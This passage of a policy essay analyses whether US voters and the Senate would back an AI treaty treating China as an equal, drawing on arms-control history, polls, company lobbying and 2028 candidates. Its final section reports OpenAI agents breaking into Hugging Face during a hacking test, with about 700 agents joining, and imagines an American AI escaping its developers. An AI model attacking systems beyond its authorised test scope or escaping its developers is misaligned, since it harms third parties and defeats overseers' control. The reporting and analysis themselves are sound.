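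A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject. That senator will want something in return, typically more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still evidence that the treaty is good, even though the president made concessions to get it, because a hawk would demand far more to endorse a bad one. Jimmy Carter nearly struck such a bargain with Senator Sam Nunn over SALT II, before the crises of 1979 made the necessary concessions too large.

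Nixon also made domestic concessions for SALT I, but they were things he already wanted. When the military chiefs asked for new weapons, he agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, which Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, noted that the Republican right wing had "nowhere else to go". Kreps and colleagues suggest that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had won the 1968 election, but that he would have had to make larger domestic concessions.

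The historical record fits this only loosely. Of the 15 arms control agreements with Moscow that they list, Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved all nine with no more than six votes against any of them. Democrats signed six, of which the Senate approved four, rejected one and never voted on the other. If the two failures were distributed at random among the 15 agreements, both would be agreements signed by Democrats about one time in seven, so the difference in success could easily be chance. The difference in Republican votes is more striking, since most Republican senators opposed two of the agreements Democrats signed, the test-ban treaty and New START.

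Those results concern senators. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to compare how ordinary Americans reacted when hawkish and dovish presidents made a conciliatory move. People had more confidence in a hawk's overture and tended to see the hawk as a moderate for making it. The hawk's advantage held even when the overture failed. But a survey experiment leaves out the months of hostile advertising that a real treaty would attract.

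Voters may also not be paying attention. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, 83 percent of Americans told pollsters they had heard little or nothing about it. An AI treaty with China would surely get more notice, but perhaps less than its opponents expect.

### Trump and his possible successors

The AI equivalent of the model's dove is a politician who would slow American development whatever China did. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar fit that description because their bill would stop American companies without waiting for Beijing. Trump, at the other extreme, told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, Roll Call reported. If he accepted a limit on American AI, senators could reasonably infer that he had seen something to justify it.

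Trump looks like a hawk on AI, but he is harder to place on China, where he looks more like a dealmaker. He has fought a trade war with Beijing and also praised Xi as a friend, and Democrats accuse him of trading away security for soybean sales. A president who might sign an agreement to get a trade deal or a successful summit sends a weaker signal than Nixon did.

Trump's own voters would probably let him accept China as an equal in frontier AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 40 percent of Republicans approved of his AI policy, 18 percent disapproved, and 42 percent weren't sure. Voters without a settled opinion often adopt the view of a leader they trust. Republicans are also less attached to an unregulated race than some of Trump's advisers have been. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted by Morning Consult in May for an advocacy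 group that favours AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters to choose between remarks by two White House officials. Twelve percent sided with David Sacks, who wanted to "let the private sector cook", and 71 percent with Scott Bessent, who promised to keep things safe.

A later Republican president might find it harder. Haig's remark was true in 1972 because the right had no strong alternative to Nixon. Four years later, Ronald Reagan's challenge made Gerald Ford drop the word "détente". A Republican without Trump's hold on the party could face a similar challenge over AI.

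A later Democratic president would have to make larger concessions than a Republican to win Senate votes for an agreement, and political polarization has increased the concessions needed. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to avoid the Senate and use executive agreements instead, so the presidents most willing to grant China equal terms may only be able to offer terms that a successor can cancel. Carter and Obama promised more military spending to win votes, and Moscow did not object. Beijing would probably object to more spending on military AI, so submarines or missile defences would be easier to offer senators.

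The senators worth winning over would be Republicans who want both safeguards and an American lead. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to Deseret News' *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). His endorsement would influence other Republicans, but because he wants to stay ahead, he could support matching safety duties for both countries much more easily than a cap on training.

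### How voters see the race with China

More Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36 percent said China was more advanced, 12 percent said the United States was, and 18 percent called the two about equal. A third weren't sure. So 54 percent rated China as about equal or ahead, although American models lead on the tests described earlier.

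A president who called China one of the leading AI powers would take little political risk at home, because most voters already believe it. That belief doesn't show that they are happy with China's position, since people who think China is ahead may want the United States to overtake it. But only 43 percent told Pew that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. The share was 56 percent among people over 64 and 26 percent among those under 30.

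Voters care more about keeping AI under control than about competing with China. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on interviews with 2,140 adults in late September, found that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), adds that slightly fewer than half consider competing with China highly important.

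The answers become less clear when pollsters make people choose between safety and the lead:

- Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Most preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans wanted regulation on those terms than opposed it.
- Fox News found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred speed in order to stay ahead of countries like China.
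- A Politico poll in September 2026 found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to put the lead first.

The wording probably explains much of the difference, since "stricter rules" and "care" sound sensible while "falling behind" sounds like losing. Most voters in an earlier Change Research survey, in March 2025, also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. Voters want both stricter rules and an American lead, and a campaign over a treaty would largely be a contest over which one they had in mind when they voted.

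Americans have softened towards China in general, but not on sharing technology. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 34 percent favour broad cuts in trade with China, down from 57 percent in 2021, though 59 percent of Republicans still do. In May, American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, classed 39 percent of its sample of 1,000 as China hawks, and even they preferred an economic deal to a hard line by 55 percent to 24. But about seven in ten Americans would ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). A president could therefore win public support fairly easily for a deal with Xi that left out chips, but Beijing would ask for them.

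### Support for an agreement and support for equal status

The May poll for ARI came closest to asking about an AI agreement with China, but it described an agreement on American terms. The pollsters told Republican voters that Trump could make Beijing accept American rules on AI in face-to-face talks. The examples were keeping AI away from terrorists and nuclear weapons, and ensuring that "America, not China, sets the global standard". 77 percent supported his negotiating such an agreement and 9 percent opposed it. Beijing would never sign it, so the result shows that Republicans don't object to negotiating with China over AI, but not how they would react to equal terms.

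Better evidence that voters would accept equal duties comes from a University of Maryland survey. Researchers gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. One counterargument was that enemies might use such weapons anyway and gain the upper hand. After hearing both sides, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for the treaty, with almost no difference between the political parties. Such a treaty would bind China and the United States equally, but it would also give an international agency authority over American weapons, which Trump's UN speech suggests he would reject.

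Voters would want proof that China was keeping an agreement on AI. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning group, 74 percent of respondents and 66 percent of Democrats did not trust China's Communist Party to keep one. Inspections would therefore make it easier to win voters' support for an agreement, even though some senators would object to foreign inspectors.

The closest substitute for a poll question about China's status is one about nuclear weapons. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, asked which countries "should be allowed to possess their own nuclear weapons". Only 11 percent chose China, but only 31 percent chose the United States and 44 percent chose no country, so many people were rejecting the weapons rather than the country. China has been a lawful nuclear-weapon state under the NPT for decades, and no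 president seems to have lost votes over it. Unpopular arrangements can last a long time if nobody campaigns against them, but a new AI treaty would require a new decision, which would be much easier to attack.

| Survey | View | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | American lead is extremely or very important | 43% | 54% | 34% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | China is level or ahead in AI | 54% | 50% | 59% |
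| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About half | About three quarters |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 76% | 73% | 80% |
| ARI, May 2026 | Trump should negotiate an agreement on American rules | – | 77% | – |
| University of Maryland | A treaty should ban lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 75% | 77% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | US companies should share AI research with Chinese ones | 10% | 12% | 15% |
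| YouGov, May 2026 | China should be allowed nuclear weapons | 11% | 8% | 11% |

None of these surveys asked whether China should have the same right to frontier AI as the United States, or a right that Japan would lack. A pollster could test how recognizing China as an equal would affect support for a treaty. Half the sample would hear about a treaty that limits the largest models in both countries and sends inspectors to both. The other half would hear about the same treaty with an added sentence recognizing China's right to build AI as advanced as America's. I would guess that this sentence would reduce support by a lot among Republicans and noticeably among Democrats, given how few in either party want to share research with Chinese companies.

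A two-power treaty might also bother Americans who don't mind accepting China as an equal, because it would rank U.S. allies below China. Gallup found that 42 percent of Americans wanted the country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, while 14 percent wanted it to work alone.

### What companies and campaign groups want

AI companies often cite competition with China to argue for policies they want on other issues. OpenAI did this in its March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. The company's immediate aim was a favourable copyright rule, and it argued that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while copyright law restricted American developers.

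OpenAI's requests to governments since then would require little of the company. Before the September summit, it called for "secure channels of communication" through which governments and infrastructure operators could share information about threats and vulnerabilities, ABC News reported. Days later, Trump and Xi announced an incident channel that roughly matches this request. Anthropic wants more, including the chip controls and narrow safety agreements that Dario Amodei has argued for. Neither company's requests depend on the United States accepting China as an equal, and Anthropic's chip policy is meant to prevent China from becoming one.

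Nvidia makes the opposite argument about chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure, arguing that they had pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei. That November he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this to say China was "nanoseconds" behind. Nvidia would gain from a deal that reopened the Chinese market but lose from one that capped training, since larger training runs need more chips. Of the big companies, it has the strongest commercial reason to want Washington to treat China as a normal customer. After the November scandal, though, its support might do a treaty more harm than good.

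Political committees have brought the same arguments into campaigns. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, partly on the grounds that it would help China. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and controls on chip exports. Both groups can therefore present themselves as tough on China, and a candidate who argued for treating China as an equal could not count on money from either.

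Safety groups are the most likely source of support for an agreement, but they too tend to avoid the language of equality, as ARI does in its poll question. The Alliance for Secure AI wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, but it did not endorse the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar and asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest, with a draft treaty that would put the same limits on both countries.

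AI company leaders would make poor advocates for a treaty. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in them. A president who needed to reassure voters would do better with a general or a hawkish senator.

### Likely candidates for 2028

In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Republican Vice President JD Vance was unsure whether the government should pause AI if it became dangerous, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up under the control of Chinese AI. His objection would not apply to a pause that both countries could verify, so he has left himself room to support one. Marco Rubio, another possible candidate, signed the AI Action Plan, which describes a race for dominance, and he would have to explain any later move towards treating China as an equal.

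Among Democrats, Ro Khanna has gone furthest by asking for a binding treaty. Roll Call reported that during Xi's visit he called for equal duties on both countries, saying "we urgently need an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a state AI law, in 2025, but he also met Xi in Beijing in 2023, mostly to discuss climate change, and an opponent could use photographs of the meeting against him.

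Candidates of both parties have reasons to favour AI safety and few reasons to mention China's status. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Neither party has a firm advantage on AI, since about four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither on it. A Democrat could promise talks with China in a primary at very little risk. In the general election, opponents would accuse the candidate of surrender, and the easiest defence would be to promise inspections and avoid the word "equal".

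### Whether danger changes the politics

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Within about two months Amodei and Altman had both slowed their companies' work, dozens of Democrats in Congress had asked for an agreement with China, and the two governments had set up their incident channel. The break-in probably contributed to these steps, but it wasn't the only cause, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold AI talks.

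The break-in seems to have influenced politicians and executives more than voters. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Change Research poll that found a majority for stricter rules was also taken before the break-in. Voters were already worried, so the next accident may again matter mainly through its effect on leaders.

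The effect would also depend on whose AI did the damage. An American system that escaped its developers would make AI look like a common danger and China a partner in containing it, whereas an attack carried out with a Chinese model would make China look like the danger. The events that kept SALT II from being ratified, including the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba and the invasion of Afghanistan, similarly made the Soviet Union look like the danger and made a treaty harder to support. Quinnipiac found that more people were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent). Someone who mainly fears misuse could as easily support tighter chip controls as a deal with Xi.

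The cryptography findings of December 2026 have so far led to more secrecy. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. American officials briefed Britain. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team, although the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

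Secrecy makes sense because anyone who learned the methods could try to use them. But Washington also has a selfish reason not to tell Beijing, since American spies could exploit a weakness in codes that China still uses. The two governments therefore have more reason to share what they know about an accident than about a discovery like this one. Chinese laboratories may find the same weaknesses within months, and their government would then have the same reason to stay silent.
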